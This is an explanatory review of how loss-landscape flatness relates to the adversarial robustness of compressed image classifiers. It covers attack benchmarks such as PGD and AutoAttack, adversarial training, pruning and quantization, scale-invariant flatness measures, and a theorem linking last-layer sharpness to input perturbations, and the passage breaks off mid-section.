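# Loss-landscape flatness and the adversarial robustness of compressed neural networks

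## Flat minima, adversarial examples and compressed models

A neural network that classifies images is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's errors on labelled examples. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. A trained network is in a flat part of the landscape if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and in a sharp part if they raise it a lot.

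A network is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input, such as an image, do not change its answer. Ordinary training does not produce this property. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that changes too small for a person to notice can fool state-of-the-art classifiers with high probability. Engineers who want to run a network on a phone or in a car also need it to be small, so they compress it by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. Researchers are interested in flatness as a possible link between robustness and compression because they can measure it and train for it.

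### Flat in the weights, flat around the input

The loss L(w, x, y) of a network depends on its weights w, an input x and the correct label y. Varying w with x and y fixed gives the loss landscape, while varying x with w and y fixed gives a different surface around one image. Authors use "flat" for both surfaces, which causes a good deal of confusion. For instance, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss around a clean image along two input directions and takes a flatter plot as a sign of a more robust model. That inference is nearly true by definition, because an attacker will usually fail if the loss cannot rise much anywhere the attacker can reach. Inferring robustness from flatness in the weights requires a further argument, because the attacker does not change the weights. Below, "flatness" always means flatness in the weights.

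Interest in flat minima originally came from research on generalization, or performance on examples outside the training set, rather than on adversarial attacks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) gives the usual reasoning. The training and test loss landscapes do not quite coincide, so the weights that minimize training loss generally do not minimize test loss. This mismatch raises test loss only slightly in a flat region but can raise it a lot in a narrow valley.

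### Attacks and budgets

An attack must be limited in how much it can change an image, because otherwise it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets two limits for CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The l2 limit of 0.5 restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it across many. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the l-infinity limit is 4/255. In all these cases the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights.

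*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes these conventions. It argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors recognize the altered images almost every time, and that results on such small images do not carry over to higher resolutions. These are fair objections to using the scores to judge a deployed system, but they matter less when comparing two networks under the same attack.

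Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general (NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out), so researchers attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

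The simplest common attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, usually from a random starting point, and after each one projects the result back into the allowed region, an operation written Π:

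xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y)) )

On one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, from 56.1% under single-step FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Even PGD can miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its use of the usual training loss, cross-entropy. When the network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and can round to exactly zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even though adversarial examples lie nearby. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that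 adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

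Compressed networks are especially exposed to this kind of error. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients vanish, such as those that round the input to a few levels, because gradient-based attacks fail on them even though they are not much more robust. Rounding inside a network could have the same effect. A claim that low precision improved robustness therefore deserves some suspicion if it was tested only with FGSM or plain PGD.

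### Adversarial training and its overfitting problem

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts, where d is the attacker's change to the input:

minimize over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + d, y) ]

The inner maximum is the robust loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation within the attack budget can cause. The clean loss is the loss on the unmodified input. In practice, each training step perturbs the current batch of images with PGD and then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed images.

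Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The CIFAR-10 network above scored 87.3% on them, while the same architecture reached 95.2% with normal training. The trade-off has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogues 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and finds a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% at the 8/255 budget and a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unmodified images. The best model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% on unmodified images.

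Adversarial training also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks became accurate classifiers under ordinary training. They argue that the boundary between classes must stay outside a box around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. This is a concern for compressing robust networks, because compression may remove capacity that robustness requires.

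Another difficulty is that adversarially trained networks get worse if training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and named it robust overfitting, and it brought flatness into the subject. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share of test images misclassified under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on training images kept falling. The error rose from 28.4% to 31.1% with an l2 budget of 128/255, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. Stopping early worked about as well as any remedy they tried, and it brought plain PGD training level with much newer methods.

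Robust overfitting looks like the generalization failure that people had long blamed on sharp minima, so Stutz and colleagues asked whether flatness of the robust loss would explain it. The distinction between robust and clean loss matters because a network can have a flat clean loss and a sharp robust one. They warn that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to track robustness.

### Four ways to shrink a network

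Pruning sets weights to zero. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, describe the simplest rule, which removes every weight whose magnitude falls below a threshold. This is called unstructured pruning because the zeros fall wherever the small weights are. The share of weights removed is the sparsity. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as convolutional filters. This leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, but the choice of what to delete is much coarser.

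Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. A common 4-bit scheme divides the range of each group of 128 weights into 15 equal steps and rounds every weight to one of the 16 resulting levels. Engineers can quantize a model after training (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

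Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 512-by-512 matrix holds 262,144 numbers, while a 512-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-512 matrix together hold 65,536, a quarter as many. The product can only approximate the original, and the approximation is better when more of the matrix's effect is concentrated in a few directions.

Unlike the other compression methods, distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The student usually has its own architecture and its own weights from the start, so it isn't the result of a small change to the teacher's weights.

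### Why anyone expects a link

The basic intuition comes from linear models. Suppose a model computes the score w·x and passes it to the loss. An attacker adds d to the input, and the score becomes w·x + w·d. One could get exactly the same score by leaving the input alone and changing the weights. Let

v = (w·d / ‖x‖²) x

Then v·x = w·d, and so

w·(x + d) = (w + v)·x

This identity turns the input change into a weight change, so if the loss is flat under weight changes of that size, the attack does not raise it. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a multiplicative version of the identity to explain where the hypothesis comes from. The identity fails for nonlinear layers, and deep networks contain many of them.

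In the linear case, the weight change v, as a fraction of the length of w, is never larger than the input change d as a fraction of the length of x. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, the 8/255 budget allows an input change of about 6.3%, and the l2 budget of 0.5 allows about 1.8%. A linear model whose loss on that image stayed level for every weight change of up to 6.3% would therefore be safe from attacks on that image within either budget.

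But v depends on x. Flatness measures usually apply one weight change to the whole dataset and average the effect on the loss. An attacker picks a different d for each image, which corresponds to a different weight change for each image. A shared weight change may raise the loss on some images and lower it on others, so the average can look flat even when each image has its own steep direction. A flat average loss therefore doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness, even before accounting for nonlinearity.

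In a deep network, the last layer multiplies its weights by features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Changing the image by d changes the features, and some shift of the last layer's weights would still produce the same output. But the size of that shift now depends on how far the features moved, and the earlier layers may greatly magnify even a tiny d. The equivalent shift can then take the weights far outside the neighbourhood where the loss is flat. Walter and colleagues obtain a result for nonlinear networks, but it holds only locally and under conditions on how strongly the earlier layers can magnify a change.

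### Compression is itself a weight change

Flatness may also help a network tolerate compression, and the argument for this is more direct because it does not require translating input changes into weight changes. Pruning sets the chosen weights to zero, quantization moves every weight to the nearest permitted level, and factorization replaces a matrix with a nearby one. Each method changes the weights from w to some w + Δ. If the loss is flat around w out to a distance that covers Δ, compression barely changes it. The argument does not cover distillation, which trains a separate network instead of perturbing w.

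*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It compares a standard GPT model with nGPT, a variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. Random noise added to all the weights, in proportion to the size of each weight matrix, raised the standard model's loss 3.5 times as fast as nGPT's, and the paper concludes that quantization should hurt nGPT less. Several quantization methods now deliberately flatten the loss; *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) lists QDrop and Bit-Shrinking among them.

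A flat minimum may not protect a model when compression moves its weights far. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) quantized 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and measured how much its perplexity (its error at predicting text) rose. Between training steps 70,000 and 143,000, the full-precision perplexity hardly changed, going from 33.7 to 35.3. The increase caused by 4-bit rounding grew from 11.4% to 517.1%, while the increase caused by 8-bit rounding stayed below 1%. Armstrong concludes that flatness at the end of training does not protect a model from coarse rounding. However, perplexity does not measure curvature, so the results are better evidence that convergence is insufficient than that flatness is. Still, the difference between 8 and 4 bits is what one would expect if 4-bit rounding moves the weights out of the region where the loss is well behaved.

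Whether this second role helps with robustness depends on which loss is flat. A flat clean loss suggests that clean accuracy will survive compression, but for robust accuracy to survive, the robust loss has to be flat around the original weights. A network that resists input changes also does not necessarily resist weight changes. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training made a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more robust to altered images but more sensitive to hardware faults that force weights to zero. Pruning also sets weights to zero, but it selects weights for being unimportant, which faults do not. The network was tiny and the results varied a lot between runs, so this is more a warning than a finding about networks in general.

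The hypothesis that flatness helps compressed networks resist attack thus splits into three questions:

1. Does flatness before compression predict how much robustness survives?
2. Does flatness rank compressed models by their robustness?
3. Does making a compressed model flatter make it more robust?

A conventionally trained network might change little under 8-bit rounding because its loss is flat, yet have a robust accuracy of nearly zero. Among trained models, flatness and robustness might rise together only because adversarial training improved both. If so, flattening the loss in some other way would not make a model more robust. Determining whether flatness itself improves robustness requires an experiment that flattens the loss, holds the rest of the training and the level of compression fixed, and then tests the resulting model with an attack at least as strong as AutoAttack.

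## How flatness is measured, and what compression changes

Second derivatives give the most direct measure of flatness. Suppose training has reached weights w where the gradient of the loss is zero. For a small weight change v,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction, so a weight change of length r raises the loss by at most about ½r²λmax. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues. If v is random noise with variance σ² in each weight, the loss rises by about ½σ²tr(H) on average. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, describe the trace as the classical measure of flatness.

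The Hessian H of a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store, so researchers find λmax by power iteration. They start from a random vector, multiply it by H, rescale the result to length one, and repeat until the vector settles on the direction of greatest curvature. Standard software can compute the product of H and a vector without forming H. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of pruning for robust networks, uses ten multiplications.

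### One function with two curvatures

Both numbers can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. For example, the model f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. If it is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(abx − 1)², any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly. At such a point the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab, so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0.

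The weights (1, 1) therefore give a top eigenvalue of 2, and the weights (10, 0.1) give 100.01. Yet both models compute f(x) = x. If an attacker changes the input to 1 + d, both output 1 + d, so they are equally robust. Increasing the first weight, a, while keeping the product of the weights at 1 can make the eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection for deep networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore changes the curvature but not the predictions.

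Stutz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a ResNet-18 they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Each of its convolutional layers feeds into batch normalization, which standardizes the layer's outputs and so cancels any rescaling of its weights. The network's top Hessian eigenvalue was 1990. Doubling the convolutional weights reduced it to 505, and halving them raised it to 7936, but all three versions misclassified 62.8% of test images under AutoAttack. Both shifts are close to a factor of four, as expected, because doubling every weight without changing the function divides second derivatives by four. Raw Hessian eigenvalues are therefore unreliable for ranking networks by robustness.

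### Neighbourhoods that grow with the weights

The usual remedy is to limit each weight change relative to the size of the weights. Stutz and colleagues allow any change v whose part in each layer l satisfies

‖vₗ‖ ≤ ξ‖wₗ‖

where ξ is a fixed fraction. They then use two measures:

average-case: mean over random v of [ L(w + v) ] − L(w)

worst-case: maximum over v of [ L(w + v) ] − L(w)

Higher values mean a sharper loss. Stutz and colleagues set ξ to 0.5 for the average case but only 0.00075 for the worst case, because the loss rises very quickly in the direction an optimizer finds. For the three rescaled networks, the average-case values were 1.21, 1.27 and 1.36, and the worst-case values were 6.48, 6.49 and 6.50. They attribute these small differences to random sampling. Retraining the same baseline made a larger difference, lowering its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1, so a gap of one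 point between two individual models could be due to chance in training.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, give every weight its own limit instead of one limit per layer. In the simplest version, no weight may change by more than a fraction ρ of its size. They also study a version that limits the Euclidean length of the vector of fractional changes. For a small radius this version connects directly to the Hessian. Define a scaled Hessian H′ with entries

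H′ᵢⱼ = |wᵢ| |wⱼ| Hᵢⱼ

At a minimum of the loss, the worst-case increase is about ½ρ²λmax(H′), and the average increase under matching random noise is about ½ρ²tr(H′). In the abx model, every entry of H′ equals (ab)² = 1, so λmax(H′) is 2 for both pairs of weights.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced, applies a similar correction to a single layer. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the rows of that layer's weight matrix, one row for each output, and let Hₛₜ be the block of second derivatives that pairs row s with row t. Then

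κ(w) = sum over all s and t of ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ)

where ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the scalar product of the two rows. Despite the name, a high value again means a sharp loss. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies the scalar products by α² and divides the second derivatives by α², so κ stays the same. Rescaling individual neurons in the layer that supplies the features can still change κ, which Petzka and colleagues fix by first normalizing the features. For linear regression with squared error, κ reduces to a constant times the squared length of the weights. The ordinary Hessian of that problem doesn't depend on the weights at all, so it cannot distinguish a model with huge weights from one with tiny weights.

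The measures give these values for the two versions of abx:

| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case increase, total change of length 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case increase, each weight changed by up to 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Relative flatness of either layer | 1 | 1 |

Researchers still use unscaled measures of flatness. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) defines flatness by the largest loss increase within a fixed radius, the measure in the third row.

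Even with a scaled neighbourhood, sharpness still depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose a classifier is right on every training example. Multiplying its final outputs by ten makes it more confident but changes neither its predicted classes nor its robust accuracy. Its cross-entropy loss shrinks and, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, so does its scaled sharpness. They therefore also compute sharpness after dividing each set of outputs by its standard deviation.

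### Flatness of the robust loss

These formulas can be applied to any loss. Using the robust loss takes much more computation because the attack must be recomputed after every weight change. An attack computed at the old weights may be weak against the new ones, and reusing it would underestimate the robust loss. For the average case, Stutz and colleagues draw ten random weight changes for each batch of 128 test images and run a 20-step PGD attack after each one. For the worst case, they optimize the weight change and the image changes together.

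The abx model shows how the clean and robust losses can differ in flatness. If the attacker can move the input x = 1 by up to 0.1, then at ab = 1 the clean loss is 0 and the robust loss is 0.005. Increasing both weights by 10% gives ab = 1.21 and raises the clean loss by 0.022. The attacker can now push the output to 1.331, so the robust loss rises by 0.050, more than twice as much.

The example also shows why loss differences are better measures of the robust loss's flatness than curvature is. The attacker does best by increasing x when ab is slightly above 1 and by decreasing x when ab is slightly below 1. This switch puts a kink in the robust loss at ab = 1, so the second derivative does not exist there, but the average-case and worst-case increases in loss are still defined.

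The eigenvalues of 1990, 505 and 7936 are for the three networks' clean loss, and the values near 1.2 and 6.5 are for their robust loss. Stutz and colleagues found that average-case flatness of the clean loss was far more weakly related to robustness than average-case flatness of the robust loss. A study that measures only clean flatness therefore does not test the more plausible version of the hypothesis.

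### The record on ordinary generalization

Researchers have tested these measures most thoroughly as predictors of accuracy on new, unmodified data, with encouraging early results. Petzka and colleagues cite a large 2020 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which flatness measures correlated with generalization better than weight norms and several other alternatives did. Petzka and colleagues also trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap (loss on new data minus loss on training data) than the Hessian trace, the weight norm and two other measures did.

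Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested larger, more modern models and found that sharpness predicted generalization much less well. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If flat models generalize better, sharpness should correlate positively with test error. Across 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, flatter ones tended to do worse on unusual kinds of images such as sketches. Across 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

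To control for architecture, dataset size and incomplete training, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, kept only those with at most 1% training error, and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. When they pooled the groups, the correlation for the scaled measure was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. This is a concern for robustness research because a training setting that affects both flatness and robustness can make one appear to predict the other.

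They also found a reason to doubt that any single measure could work for all data. Their simplified model is essentially many copies of abx side by side, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Under one natural scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. For example, a model with coefficients (3, 0) has lower average-case sharpness than one with (2, 2), at 3 against 4, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 3 against 2. Rescaling affects neither measure, but the average-case measure is the better guide if most of the true coefficients are zero, and the worst-case measure is better if they are spread evenly.

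Newer proposals have not settled which measure to use. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) defines sharpness through an entropy of the Hessian, and reports a strong correlation with generalization and a training method that outperforms earlier ones. But scaled sharpness also did well on small datasets when Kwon and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and it failed in the broader comparison two years later. Invariance to rescaling rules out some bad measures, but it doesn't show that a measure is good. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts a 2023 analysis by Kristiadi and colleagues, which showed that invariance comes automatically for any network if one states how one measures distance between weights and converts that distance correctly. In the LeNet5 experiment, the Fisher-Rao norm was the only competing measure that was invariant, and it had the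 weakest correlation.

A result from one measure on one family of models therefore deserves limited trust. These findings don't refute a link between flatness and adversarial robustness, which is a different quantity and usually involves a different loss.

### Which numbers to perturb after pruning

Measuring the flatness of a pruned network also requires choosing whether to perturb the removed weights, which are still there as zeros. A limit proportional to each weight's own size keeps them at zero, while a limit proportional to the layer's norm lets them move. The first scaled neighbourhood therefore tests flatness only over the remaining weights, and the second also includes the removed ones.

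Suppose pruning has removed 90% of a layer's weights, and a random change of fixed length is spread evenly over all the positions. About 90% of its squared length then falls on removed weights. Reapplying the pruning mask discards that part, so the kept weights receive only about a tenth of the intended squared change. Near a minimum, this reduces the average-case loss increase about tenfold, and the network looks flat merely because it is sparse. Without reapplying the mask, the test is run on a network with weights that the deployed model doesn't have.

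Perturbing only the kept weights, and scaling the change to them, avoids both problems. When Piras and colleagues fine-tune a network after pruning, they restrict the perturbation to kept weights in this way. With m for the pruning mask and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, they minimize over w

maximum over v of L_robust((w + v) ⊙ m), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ in each layer

with γ between 0.001 and 0.0075 depending on the network and dataset. This flattens the loss for a fixed mask but has no bearing on whether a slightly different mask would have been much worse.

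One could also measure flatness by perturbing the mask itself. Its entries are zeros and ones, so the smallest change that preserves the sparsity is to swap one kept weight for one removed weight. One could then take the average or worst loss increase over masks a few swaps away. Piras and colleagues measure a related quantity, mask stability, which is the share of entries that differ between the first mask of the search and the mask at a later epoch. This captures how much the mask changed during the search, not how much the loss rises when the mask changes. A search could change few entries and still end at a mask where one swap raises the loss a lot.

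Several pruning methods learn an importance score for each weight and keep the weights with the highest scores. Piras and colleagues measure and reduce sharpness with respect to these scores while searching for the pruning mask. They argue that the ranking of the scores, not of the weights, determines the mask.

The true derivative of the loss with respect to a score is zero except where the mask changes and the loss jumps, and there it doesn't exist. Suppose we keep the higher-scoring of two weights, with scores 0.50 and 0.49. Raising the second score by 0.005 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.02 swaps the weights and the loss jumps. Score-based methods therefore use a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss with the real mask but computes gradients as if each mask entry rose one-for-one with its score.

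Differentiating a second time under the same pretence gives wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ as the second derivative for scores i and j, where H is the ordinary Hessian at the pruned weights. This matrix differs from the earlier scaled Hessian H′ only in signs, which don't affect the eigenvalues, and in counting removed weights at the size they had before pruning. A score-space eigenvalue therefore describes how the loss would curve if weights could fade in and out gradually. That may well help guide a search, but it doesn't measure the effect of an actual swap.

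Piras and colleagues also report a measure whose definition uses no derivatives. They search for the score change, within a scaled limit, that raises the robust loss the most, and record the increase. They recompute the mask after each change, so this measure does include the effect of real swaps, although the search still relies on the estimated gradients. It is more convincing than the first measure for judging flatness over masks.

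### Rounding and the return of scale

Quantization causes the same problem with derivatives. If the permitted values of a weight are a distance q apart, rounding to the nearest one moves the weight by at most q/2. The stored weight can then change only by multiples of q, so infinitesimal changes are impossible. If training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, small changes to the copy usually leave the rounded weight the same, so the loss as a function of the copy is again a step function.

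There are a few ways to measure flatness under quantization. One is to treat the rounded weights as ordinary real numbers and compute a Hessian there, which describes the surrounding continuous landscape but not the neighbouring points that quantization permits. Another is to move weights by whole quantization levels and record the loss. A third is to add continuous noise of roughly the size of the rounding error to the full-precision model before quantizing it. The noise test in *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* came close to this third method, which is a sensible way to predict how well a model will tolerate rounding. Only moving weights by whole levels directly tests whether an already quantized model is flat among its permitted neighbours.

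Rounding weights to a grid also complicates the rescaling objection. Suppose both weights of abx are rounded to a shared grid with steps of 0.5. The weights (1, 1) are already on the grid, so they don't change. The weights (10, 0.1) become (10, 0), and the model outputs zero for every input. Magnitude pruning with a shared threshold of 0.5 has the same effect. The two versions were equally accurate and equally robust before compression, but only the first still works afterward. Here the second version's raw eigenvalue of 100.01 was a useful sign of the risk, while the scaled measures couldn't reveal it because they have the same value for both versions.

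If each layer instead has its own grid, with steps proportional to the layer's largest weight, the difference disappears. So a flatness measure must be invariant to rescaling if it is meant to predict the robustness of a given function, but this invariance can be a mistake if the measure is meant to predict the damage from compression. In that case the neighbourhood should match the changes the compression method makes.

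### Comparing models of different sizes

Finally, compression often changes the number of parameters, which makes flatness harder to compare. The Hessian trace sums curvature over all parameters, so it tends to fall when weights are removed, even if the remaining weights are not in a flatter region. Dividing by the number of parameters helps account for the different count, but not for the different roles the parameters now play.

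Low-rank factorization can change a model's measured flatness without changing the function it computes. For a model with a single weight c = 1 and the loss ½(c − 1)², the second derivative is 1. Writing c as a product ab leaves the function unchanged, but the Hessian's top eigenvalue becomes a² + b², which is at least 2. The problem is worse for full matrices, because if W = UV, then UA and A⁻¹V have the same product for every invertible matrix A. Scaling the neighbourhood to each layer's norm cancels the effect of multiplying one factor by a number and dividing the other by it, but not the effect of a general A.

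Studies differ in whether they compare flatness across architectures. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture, on the grounds that a different width or depth gives a different loss surface. Stutz and colleagues did most of their analysis on one architecture, but they also plotted models from RobustBench, mostly larger Wide ResNets, on the same flatness scale. Relative flatness is measured on a single layer, which avoids part of the problem, although that layer may also have changed size.

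Comparing flatness across sparsity levels can mislead even when the architecture is fixed. Piras and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with HARP, a score-based method. At a score radius of 0.01, the worst-case increase in robust loss was 0.22 at 80% sparsity and 0.11 at 99%, so by this measure the sparser network was about twice as flat. But its robust accuracy before fine-tuning was lower, at 40.99% against 48.88%. The sparser network keeps fewer weights, so fewer swaps are possible near the cut-off, which may explain its lower sharpness. A fair test of whether flatness can be used to rank pruned models by robustness would compare models with the same architecture and sparsity.

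## What theory proves about flatness and input perturbations

In a linear model, changing the input has the same effect as a corresponding change to the weights. Walter and colleagues extend this argument to image classifiers by using the last layer of a deep network, which is linear before softmax is applied, even though the network as a whole is not. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which covers everything before the last layer, and the last layer's weight matrix w. For an input x, the product wφ(x) gives the logits, one score per class, which softmax converts into class probabilities p.

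Their theorem concerns the loss, not the predicted class. They count a network as robust at an image if no input change of Euclidean length δ or less raises the loss by more than a tolerance ε. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so when the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), that probability is more than half and the network's prediction is correct. A guarantee with a small enough ε therefore also rules out misclassification.

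### From a changed image to changed weights

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant C of the feature extractor, which is the largest factor by which the extractor can magnify a change in its input. If an attacker moves the image by at most δ, the features move by at most Cδ. If the clean image's features have length at least r, they move by at most a fraction Cδ/r of their own length. Any such movement is a rotated and rescaled copy of φ(x), so for some rotation A,

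φ(x + d) = φ(x) + Δ · Aφ(x), with Δ ≤ Cδ/r

The second step moves this change from the features to the weights:

wφ(x + d) = (w + ΔwA) φ(x)

The attacked image with the original weights thus gives the same output as the clean image with altered weights. The alteration has size Δ‖w‖, a fraction Δ of the size of w, so a relative measure of flatness fits the problem. The approach builds on work by Petzka and colleagues, who split the generalization gap into one part for how well the training sample represents the data and another for how strongly small feature changes affect the loss.

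The third step is a Taylor expansion of the loss around w:

change in loss ≤ Δ‖w‖ · ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½Δ²κ + remainder

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient of this one image's loss with respect to the last layer, and κ is ‖w‖² tr(H), where H is the corresponding Hessian. Walter and colleagues call κ relative sharpness, a simplified version of relative flatness that is never smaller than the full measure.

At a minimum where the gradient is zero, the first term disappears. With k classes and m features, they then obtain

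rise in loss ≤ C²δ²κ / (2r²) + kmC⁶δ³ / (24r³)

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss should not rise by more than ε. The radius grows as κ falls, but only up to a limit, because the second term does not contain κ. For a ten-class network with 512 features, inputs scaled to have length at most one, C = r = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 0.13. Doubling C while keeping r fixed cuts the limit to a quarter of that value.

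Walter and colleagues do not present these as guarantees that are tight in practice. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that computing C exactly is NP-hard. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

### Flatness as confidence

For cross-entropy and a single image, κ has a simple closed form:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖²

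The middle factor measures how uncertain the network is. It equals 0.5 when two classes split the probability equally, about 0.02 when one of two classes has 99% of it, and approaches zero as the network becomes certain. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a network that is certain of a wrong answer is just as flat, by this measure, as one that is equally certain of the right answer, if the other two factors are the same.

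Measuring flatness in other layers does not avoid this in a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, because the earlier layers add no curvature of their own. Their Hessians are the last layer's curvature passed backwards through the weights, so if that curvature vanishes, it vanishes in every layer. The argument does not cover transformers, because attention adds curvature. Walter and colleagues also computed κ in four shallower layers of one network, using 500 images, and found the same pattern during an attack as in the last layer.

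Other sharpness measures share κ's problem, as Andriushchenko and colleagues' point about scaled-up outputs suggested. On a correctly classified image, the Hessian shrinks exponentially as the last layer is scaled up, while the weights grow only in proportion to the scaling factor. Any sharpness score that multiplies a power of the Hessian by a power of the weights therefore goes to zero, unless one first divides out the scale of the logits.

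### Flat regions where the answer is wrong

Walter and colleagues used standard training for four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and measured κ at every step. On CIFAR-10, κ rose at first, peaked around the point where the prediction flipped, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising into the tens. At a cross-entropy loss of 20, the network gives the correct class a probability of about two in a billion. On CIFAR-100, the clean images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in very flat ones.

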